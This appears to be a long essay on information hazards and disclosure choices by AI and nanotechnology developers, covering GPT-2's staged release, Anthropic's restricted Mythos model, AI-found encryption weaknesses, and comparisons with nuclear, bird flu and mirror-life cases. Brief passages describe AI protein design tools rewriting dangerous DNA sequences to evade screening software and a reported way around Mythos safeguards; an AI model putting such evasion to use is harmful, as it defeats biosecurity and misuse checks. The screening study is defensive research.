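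Careless publicity can also cause what Crawford and colleagues call "idea inoculation," in which people hear a bad version of a good idea and then dismiss the better version. Drexler believes something similar happened to molecular manufacturing. This risk is a reason to present an unfamiliar danger well the first time, even if nobody would ever act violently on a misreading.

### Exceptions to honesty

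Bostrom suggested that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to truth might itself be an information hazard. He called it a norm hazard, the risk that people will damage the fragile habit of truthfulness if they make exceptions when it is convenient. For example, if an expert misleads the public once for a good cause, others may use that as an excuse to do the same for worse causes.

Some philosophers think scientists have more freedom than this. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that they have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. According to Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), John reasons that many people have a naive idea of how science works, so seeing its untidy reality may destroy their trust in well-supported conclusions. He adds that admitting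 uncertainty about climate change can lead to inaction. He therefore argues that an overly precise estimate might lead people towards true beliefs and sensible policies, though he accepts that honesty should be the default.

Figdor replies that John takes people's deference to science for granted. The public chooses among scientists, companies, campaigners and television channels, so openness and honesty matter most for institutions that people do not automatically trust. AI companies fit that description well, because many people already suspect their warnings are marketing. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

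The philosopher Byron Hyde argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. He considers it a serious problem that lying works, and recommends teaching people that science is fallible. A fall in trust may also be the right response. People should trust an AI company's product less, for example, if its safety tests have gone badly.

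Experts can also be wrong about what the public can bear. Moore (2018), replying to John, cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would usually not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis, partly because they feared suicide, without good evidence. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that people lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good.

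Careful wording can also become deceptive. One reasonable test is whether the speaker would willingly explain the choice of words in public. A company could admit that it wrote "in a test" because readers had mistaken an earlier test for a real incident, but it would be much more embarrassed to admit that it left out a figure for being alarming.

### The public's right to decide

Advanced AI could affect everyone, so everyone has a claim to a say in what happens to it. Openness in government is necessary for democratic self-rule, as Aftergood (2006) writes in *The Limits of Transparency*. He also reports Kristin Lord's counterargument that information about a country's military weakness may encourage a stronger country to attack it. The public's claim to information therefore has limits.

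Citizens can usually judge a policy without knowing how to build the technology. To decide whether to regulate AI, they need to know what the danger is, how likely experts think it is, what the evidence is and who would gain from each policy. They don't need the code that would let someone repeat a dangerous attack. Kantrowitz drew a similar line between the science of decoys and the design of a particular decoy. The line is harder to draw when the evidence for a danger consists of the dangerous details. In that case, independent experts can examine the details in private and publish their conclusions.

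The public may still misread those conclusions and vote for a bad law. But if a small group of insiders decides instead, they can also be wrong, and they may have more to gain from a particular answer. Bostrom considered giving outsiders more influence over which research to pursue, because scholars tend to think their own field deserves support. He contrasted this with an almost unlimited commitment to free inquiry, and did not decide which was better.

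Kantrowitz proposed a Science Court to help the public judge technical disputes. Experts on opposite sides would question each other in public about the facts and leave the policy decision to others. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, four scientists tried it on missile defence at Dartmouth College in 1985 and found that they agreed on a surprising amount. Critics objected that many disputes are really about values, and the idea never caught on. But a list of points that opposing experts accept would be useful context for a warning about AI, and harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

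### Which kinds of care are justified

None of these objections rules out better wording and added context, as long as they are honest. They conceal nothing from the public and give insiders no special power. They also help when many people speak on the subject, because journalists can check careless accounts against careful ones. They will often fail, since news stories omit caveats, but trying them takes very little effort.

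Telling a chosen group first is justified when its members can do something useful that the public can't, such as fixing a fault or finding a mistake in the evidence. The group should be small, because each extra member could leak the information, but it should include people who are independent of the speaker and willing to disagree. No such group exists for a general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, because no small group can settle the matter for everyone else.

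Delay needs a purpose and an end date. A week for a second opinion or a few months for a repair can be worthwhile, but an open-ended delay amounts to silence. A speaker should also consider who else might publish during the delay, and how accurately.

Permanent silence is easiest to defend for data hazards, as long as voters can judge the risk without the details. Even in biology, where such details can be deadly, experts disagree about how much to hide. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one biosecurity expert recommends limiting secrecy so that people can solve problems better, another wants more open discussion of threats, and a third stresses sensitive handling for diplomatic reasons.

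Silence about the general dangers of AI or molecular manufacturing is much harder to justify. Its advocates would have to show that a carefully worded warning is likely to mislead a person or government capable of enormous damage, and that this outweighs the harm the warning might prevent. The firebomb at Altman's home and the bombs in Mexico were terrible for the victims, but they do not show this. The race between the United States and China comes closer to showing it, but companies seeking money and lighter regulation would have promoted that race anyway.

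## What AI and nanotechnology developers disclose and withhold

Developers of AI and molecular manufacturing have tried almost every kind of precaution, from wording things more carefully to saying nothing. They have made rules for withholding blueprints, kept research private, held back finished models and, in December 2026, concealed the details of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. It is often hard to tell whether these decisions worked, because nobody can observe the harm that secrecy prevents.

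### The Foresight Guidelines

The oldest of these policies, the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, covers machines that nobody has built. The Foresight Institute and a related group, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, produced the first draft at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The guidelines are voluntary rules for future developers, and the central rule is that no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

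Some of the rules deal with information. Developers should encrypt any instructions a device carries for its own manufacture, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. This would prevent machines from evolving through small mistakes, as living things do. Developers should also, where possible, share the ability to design new molecular machines only with responsible parties who accept the guidelines. Anyone could have finished products that met the rules.

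The guidelines restrict data hazards, mainly to prevent accidents and abuse. They don't restrict discussion of grey goo, and trying to stop it would have been futile thirteen years after *Engines of Creation* publicized the idea. They could even correct the misreading that replicators would inevitably replicate uncontrollably, because they describe how to build ones that couldn't.

Nobody knows whether the rules work, because molecular manufacturing does not exist yet. Their obvious weakness is that one capable developer who rejects them could undo the restraint of all the others. For now, the companies closest to the technology publish a good deal. Cowie and colleagues, for example, described how they placed carbon pairs on silicon and how often they failed. Publishing such details is sensible when the product is an X made of 18 atoms. Deciding when to stop will be much harder, because each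 paper will probably look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, withheld far more. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It would usually do so only when it expected a specific safety benefit.

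Soares worried that a better understanding of how to build safe AI might also help others build powerful AI sooner. He also thought privacy would help the researchers think, since people who have to ask whether each new idea is safe to publish may start avoiding the most promising ones.

Two years later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that the research had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because researchers who publish everything have not solved the problem either. But secrecy kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes, as Kantrowitz would have expected, and they still cannot judge whether the unpublished work contained anything dangerous.

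In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who had kept their research private for fear of hastening AI thus became some of its loudest public critics. The two policies are consistent if technical insights help people build AI and warnings of extinction mostly do not. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI casts doubt on the second assumption.

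### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in convincing English. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code from the public. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

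OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave several universities access so they could study misuse. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the models that Tice and colleagues trained for a 2026 experiment.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) is OpenAI's report on what it learned from the process. In one survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for text from a version half the size. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. At the time of the report, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

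Many researchers were critical. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" made a precaution sound more like a statement of fact.

The model was also hard to keep secret. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released theirs, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to produce. Leahy's restraint made no difference once others had decided to publish, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

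The absence of misuse could mean either that the precaution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation fits better, because little seems to have gone wrong after the full model became available. Still, much more capable models later made convincing fake text easy to produce, so OpenAI's warning was arguably early rather than wrong. An early warning may lead people to take the next one less seriously.

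### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model so good at hacking that releasing it would help attackers. It gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model to secure software. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, began with partners including Microsoft, Google and Apple and grew to around 200 organisations, among them NATO. Within weeks the programme had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

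This was a better case for restricted release than GPT-2, because the chosen organisations could use their early access to repair software flaws before attackers found them. Nobody can repair the public's vulnerability to fake news in the same way.

However, repairs were much slower than discoveries. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs the model had found. Few projects have Mozilla's resources. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of them, about 6%, had a patch. An attacker could not immediately use most of the disclosed flaws. Even so, the time gained by keeping the model from the public helps only projects with enough people to do the repairs.

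Critics accept that Mythos is good at hacking but dispute how far ahead of other models it was. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said it was probably the best model for finding bugs but not an "unbeatable cyber God". He thought Anthropic had played up the gap. Krikorian also considers the ability real but not unique. He cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, a difference far too small to rank them.

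In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be careful, but the model's advantage was likely to last months rather than years.

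Exaggerating the model's lead over others could also do harm. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Stamos thought the company was partly responsible for the order. If he is right, officials heard a warning about a powerful model, wrongly concluded that nobody else had anything like it, and took away a tool that defenders were using.

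That explanation is plausible but unproven. According to Krikorian, Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that the same method worked on other public models. The White House adviser David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the problem. The government published no technical finding that would show which account was correct.

### The encryption rumours of November 2026

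Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank accounts, messages and state secrets private, is a revealing case. Encryption depends on problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of these problems, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published "post-quantum" standards designed to resist attacks by such computers. Governments and companies are still moving to these standards.

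In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Mythos Preview had discovered a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum cryptography standard. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. Anthropic had little reason to delay disclosure for long, because cryptographers test candidates openly to keep weak methods from becoming standards.

In November Anthropic took more care with four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies two of the standards NIST had already adopted. It shared drafts with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, who had them by 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*.

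Rumours started before the papers came out. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, gives a timeline that begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI labs were withholding startling cryptographic results. The next day the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, though its headline made clear this was a rumour. By the weekend, people were claiming that an AI lab had broken 2048-bit RSA, a method that protects online banking. *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, by Metz, reports that Elon Musk said he had heard this "from a few people". Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

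The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, then posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. Anthropic published the papers that evening, 30 November. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattice methods. More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group over the weekend, and they agreed that the new attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

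Elliot Glazer, one of the critics thezvi quotes, called the secrecy shameful and blamed it for unnecessary panic. In reply, thezvi said people were blaming Anthropic for how others had covered the story. Two weeks for experts to check a difficult result seems reasonable, and it allowed an independent assessment to appear on the same day as the papers. But after *Nature*'s article appeared, Anthropic could have published a short note saying that the papers put no deployed system at risk. This would not have helped attackers and might have stopped the RSA rumour.

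### The announcements of December

A second set of discoveries was still secret. The main announcements about it came within five days:

- On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive systems and also breaks foreign codes, urged the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use.
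- Late that night, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies published a joint statement supporting the move. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it."
- On 3 December NIST (2026) issued its own statement on what recent research meant for cryptographic security.
- In the same few days, newspapers reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.
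- On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic described the discoveries in a joint statement.

On the first day, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" in its own notice but also signed a statement with two other agencies saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that the NSA's notice was mainly for the operators of classified and military networks. Both messages can be true, since a weakness may be serious for secrets that must be kept for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. But the public read them side by side. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

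The phrase "immediate and widespread" was also ambiguous. It ruled out a threat that was both, but not one that was immediate and narrow, or widespread and a few years away.

Prince's warning was alarming and contained few facts, but he did tell people what to do. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*, a Reuters report, quotes him as admitting that he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. Asked what was vulnerable, he advised assuming that the most common older methods were. This advice was useful to defenders, but it also showed potential attackers where to look.

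Accounts of the NSA's request differ slightly. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press coverage, describes a request, made before the November rumours, to limit the work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the labs to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He adds that officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption.

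### The statement of 5 December, claim by claim

The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic is five short paragraphs long. Nearly every sentence guards against misuse or misreading, and a few guard against both, but a few others leave room for one or the other.

Both companies found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Readers can infer from the word "unreleased" that the public cannot ask a chatbot to repeat the discovery. The statement refers only to "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", so it does not point attackers to a particular method. However, it discloses that the companies made their discoveries separately. This is honest and explains the urgency, but it is also an idea hazard because rivals learn that more than one team has succeeded.

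The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so AI did not damage a system that had been sound. This also implies that an ordinary software update won't be enough, and that somebody else could have found them already.

**They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.** This sentence is the most important safeguard against misreading, because readers learn from it that a safe alternative exists and that they have time to adopt it. The statement gives no timeframe, however. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. His account is compatible with the statement but much less reassuring.

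Calling a threat "not immediate" can also make people too relaxed. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. An attack that becomes practical in five years could therefore expose a medical record sent today.

**The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.** This coordinated disclosure reached people who could start replacing vulnerable systems. Readers also learn that the government had a say in the wording. Outsiders can't check whether the companies acted promptly, because the companies withheld the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei reports that private conversations had been under way since the summer. There is a case for withholding the exact dates, since they might help a rival work out which models made the discoveries and how long it took. Withholding them also protects the companies from being asked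 whether they waited too long.

The discoveries are the ones behind the government's warning and are unrelated to the lattice papers. These two sentences are there only to prevent misreading. They reveal almost nothing, because the government had already confirmed that undisclosed discoveries existed.

**Everyone should move to the new standards, as the companies are doing.** This gives readers a way to protect themselves without having to understand the weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own deadline by several years, to the first half of 2027. Taking on that much work is better evidence of sincere concern than strong wording. Other companies acted similarly. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press report, says that Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, several years ahead of the American and British goal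 of the start of 2031.

The name "post-quantum" makes this advice easy to misread because it suggests that the danger begins only when someone builds a quantum computer. Prince proposed "post-AI" as a more appropriate name. The statement keeps the official term and doesn't explain whether the new weaknesses are related to quantum computers.

The companies say defenders must hurry because American labs are not the only developers. It is true that there are others, but the companies name no rival and give no evidence of how close one might be, so the claim could encourage a race.

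The companies test their models to give defenders time. This explanation responds to the suspicion that they were looking for ways to break encryption for their own ends. They never mention the reported request to pause, and this explanation is the closest they come to answering it. A reader cannot tell whether they refused the request, accepted it in part or had already resumed work.

Developers have restricted access, tightened security and withheld their methods. These measures are the main protection against misuse. Developers are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks. The internal safeguards matter because an employee or intruder might otherwise get such help from a more capable model than any available to customers.

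Eurasia Review had proposed a useful standard for announcements like this one. Each should be short and dated, and should state what is established, who has checked it, what remains unsupported and what people should do. If details must stay secret, it should also state when to expect another update. The joint statement gives good guidance on what to do, but it names no independent reviewer and promises no further updates. The closest thing to outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate danger.

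### Two discoveries in one news story

Some reporters confused the secret weaknesses with Anthropic's lattice papers. The clearest example is Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which reported that the NSA had cited advances "like the Anthropic research" on two post-quantum standards. The NSA had not said which research it meant, and the joint statement later ruled out the lattice papers.

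Other outlets suggested a link without stating one. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* described the papers under the heading "What prompted the warning". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* wrote that the warning "followed" Anthropic's disclosure. The warning did come later, but many readers will take "followed" to mean that the disclosure caused it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* covered the warning and the disclosure in one article without falsely connecting them, but didn't tell readers that they were separate.

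Confusing the two discoveries could delay adoption of the new standards. The secret weaknesses are a reason to adopt those standards quickly, but the lattice papers raise distant doubts about two of them, so someone who thinks the papers caused the warning may wait for something better. Before the full papers came out, the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter predicted that organisations would move away from lattice methods. The review group advised against delay because the older systems would be much easier for a quantum computer to break.

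An attentive reporter could have noticed the problem on 2 December, because the NSA would be unlikely to have urged everyone to adopt the new standards quickly if it had been alarmed by a flaw in them. Reuters did report that Anthropic's result had little practical impact, and that some cryptographers therefore suspected an undisclosed discovery.

Others concluded the opposite, that there had never been anything to worry about because the published papers were harmless. As thezvi points out, this was also wrong. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Mallory Knodel (2026) sensibly criticised the "breathless commentary" before the papers appeared and concluded that there was plenty of time to continue moving to new standards. Her article came out the day after the NSA's notice but assessed only the lattice results. A reader could easily take her reassurance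 to cover both discoveries.

The officials and companies share responsibility for these errors. Two days after the most famous AI company in the field published papers on cryptography, they announced that AI had found something important and refused to say what. People naturally assumed the announcement referred to those papers, the only research anyone could read. One sentence on 2 December saying that the lattice papers were a separate matter would have revealed very little to an attacker. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the distinction on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), and the companies did so a day later.

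The joint statement cited Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, slightly misread the statement. It presented the sentence as the companies' own words and took it as an apparent sign that their tests were continuing. That may be right, since the companies clearly agreed with her, but they had not said that the tests were continuing.

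### The argument over a pause

Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supports caution in disclosing discoveries, which she distinguishes from slowing the research that produces them. When a discovery threatens systems already in use, she thinks the researchers who made it should coordinate with governments and other cryptographers, especially if defenders need time to respond.

Goldwasser opposes slowing research because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which supports this point. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But her view is common in a field that has been arguing with the NSA about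 open research since the 1970s.

The officials' fear of theft is a serious objection to her argument, because adversaries can steal a discovery from a company's computers only after someone has made it. A pause that only delayed adversaries could still be worthwhile. A year's delay could prevent a great deal of harm if hospitals and banks replaced their old systems in that time.

Whether a pause makes sense probably depends on what the researchers are attacking. Defenders already know they should replace the older methods, so they gain little from a faster way to break them. Further attacks on the new standards are much more valuable, because much of the world is about to depend on those standards and a flaw would be easier to fix now than in 2031. Anthropic's lattice papers, for example, lowered confidence in one family of methods and raised it in another, which helps people choose between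 them.

Limiting the first kind of work to small, secure teams while leaving the second open would address most of Goldwasser's objection and much of the government's concern. The division would be imperfect because a technique developed against one method may work on another. Independent cryptographers would be well placed to judge how to separate the two kinds of work, but the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately for months before most of these cryptographers could take part.

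## How the norms compare with those of other dual-use science

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers were arguing about what to publish long before AI companies existed. All three fields do dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for good or harm, but they have settled on very different rules. Much of the difference comes from who could use the information and whether anyone could build a defence in time.

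### The physicists' attempt at silence

On 2 February 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about uranium. If a splitting uranium atom released spare neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, describe his proposal that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons turned out to exist.

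In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris found that uranium fission releases neutrons. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the result secret, while Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it, according to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's information office. The secrecy effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to take part. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, he apparently refused because an American journal had published one letter on the subject, submitted before everyone in the United States had joined the agreement. Publication then continued freely for about a year, although a few physicists withheld their own papers.

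Joliot-Curie's refusal resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one party's decision to publish undid the others' restraint. But he had some reason to doubt that the others were keeping their promise, and his team had made the discovery independently. A voluntary agreement among rivals works only if every important rival joins before the first result is published.

In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed about uranium, and self-censorship became fairly complete later that year. The physicists withheld Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that this cheap material could be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption, and the project there relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's figure might have exposed the error. This is good evidence that withholding a single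 number can matter, though the German project was small and might have failed anyway.

Censorship protected the data on fission, but the lack of publications also revealed the idea of a bomb. TIME reported that so little new research was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

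### The hydrogen bomb article

After the war, the United States replaced the physicists' agreement with a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the government suppress information about nuclear weapons, even information it did not produce. The Progressive's *WRESTLING WITH LEVIATHAN* calls this power astonishingly broad. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because a private citizen's idea about bomb design can be secret from the moment they have it.

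The Progressive, a political magazine, tested that law in 1979 when it planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out mostly from public sources and interviews. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) describes how the court temporarily barred publication on 9 March and held a further hearing a week later. The judge then granted an injunction, one of the few in American history to stop a story from appearing, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

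Judge Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have any rights. This argument has the same weakness as others based on a tiny chance of a vast harm. It does not depend on how much the article would have helped anyone build a bomb, which was the point in dispute.

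The government dropped the case after other people published similar material, and the article appeared that November. Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded* notes that independent experts thought the article contained no secret. Morland had learned by then that it contained some technical errors. The Progressive claimed that the lawsuit had released far more technical information than the article did. The magazine was not neutral, but its claim is plausible because the government had to explain to a court which passages were dangerous and why.

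The law has probably been more useful for protecting engineering details than general principles, which physicists elsewhere could work out for themselves. Lewis and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge does not give a small group a nuclear weapon, because only something like a state can build one. This limits the harm if nuclear secrets leak, a safeguard that software secrets lack.

### The bird flu papers

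Biologists have relied much more on journals and funding bodies. In 2003, 32 journal editors agreed to take more care with papers that might help someone make a biological weapon. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that the editors also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to check the work. These aims conflict whenever the dangerous part of a paper is its method.

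The norms of dual-use biology conflicted badly in 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. The natural virus had killed about half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method.

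A US advisory board recommended that journals publish both papers without the full details. Its members said, in a comment quoted by The Scientist, that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits". Supporters of publication replied that people who monitor wild birds needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe the dilemma by treating nature as one of the adversaries, because hiding the mutations from terrorists also hides them from people watching for the natural virus.

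Influenza researchers paused this kind of work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within a few months. The same month, the government announced a policy for research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that officials would look for risks in such projects and could respond by classifying the research or ending its funding. The policy mainly moved the decision earlier, to a stage when fewer people know about a result and stopping is easier.

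The dispute also involved a misreading of early accounts, which many people took to mean that the new virus killed the ferrets it reached through the air. Fouchier later explained that ferrets infected this way had not died, although some had after receiving large doses directly. Outsiders could not check this while the paper was unpublished.

To judge how hazardous a result is, Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the most hazardous information is the piece that would be hardest to find. A finding can also become more dangerous over time, as a published viral genome does once laboratories can cheaply build a virus from its sequence.

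The risk of publishing also depends on who the likely adversaries are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know anything that is easy to discover, so publishing it adds little risk. If they are many and unskilled, even an easy discovery may be beyond most of them, so publishing it could help them more. An AI system that explains technical papers well could weaken this distinction by helping unskilled people do what previously took training.

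Most of this judgement falls to individual scientists, who often have little to guide them. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that in government work a newly discovered vulnerability may automatically be secret, while researchers outside government who stumble on something dangerous need guidelines and don't have them.

### The mirror life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to publicise the little-known danger of mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that predators might be unable to eat it. They could not rule out lethal infections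 in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Some members had hoped to create one. An accompanying technical report of about 300 pages acknowledged that publication would draw attention to something destructive, but gave two reasons to publish. Well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably carry on until they succeeded. And because success would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, a malicious group could do little with the warning for now, while funders and governments could use the time to keep mirror bacteria hard to make.

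The first reason had a precedent in the mousepox experiment. The Australian government favoured publishing that result partly to warn other laboratories, which might otherwise make the same modification to a more dangerous virus without realising what it would do.

The warning seems to have worked quickly. Two members of the group write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting in February 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for it, although the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but as of February 2026 no major scientific body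 had adopted one.

AI companies could not expect a similar result from a similar warning. Very few scientists were trying to make mirror bacteria, nobody was selling them, and Adamala and colleagues judged the benefits to be small and mostly available by other means. Advanced AI already earns a lot of money, so a developer that stopped would give up far more.

The danger may also be smaller than the group feared. According to Ireland, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could escape immune systems is less certain. Speakers at a National Academies workshop said that there was significant uncertainty about the risk and that experts' assessments of it differed. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025), in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises a proposal to replace a ban with a series of decision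 points, at which scientists would check whether it was safe to continue.

### Managed access and the American policy of 2026

Biologists have also borrowed from computer security. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI protein design tools could rewrite such sequences to get past the screening software. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of the rewritten versions got through.

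The team worked with four DNA companies to repair the software, and published in *Science* only after the improved versions were in use. The journal article appeared almost two years after the first technical report. It describes the problem and the repair openly, but a separate organisation holds the most sensitive data and code, and releases them to people who can show who they are and why they need them. Other scientists can therefore check the work without the details being public. The arrangement depends on the organisation's judgement and on approved users not leaking the material.

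US government policy changed again on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. The definition covers creating mirror organisms. An independent body reviews borderline projects before an agency can fund them. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

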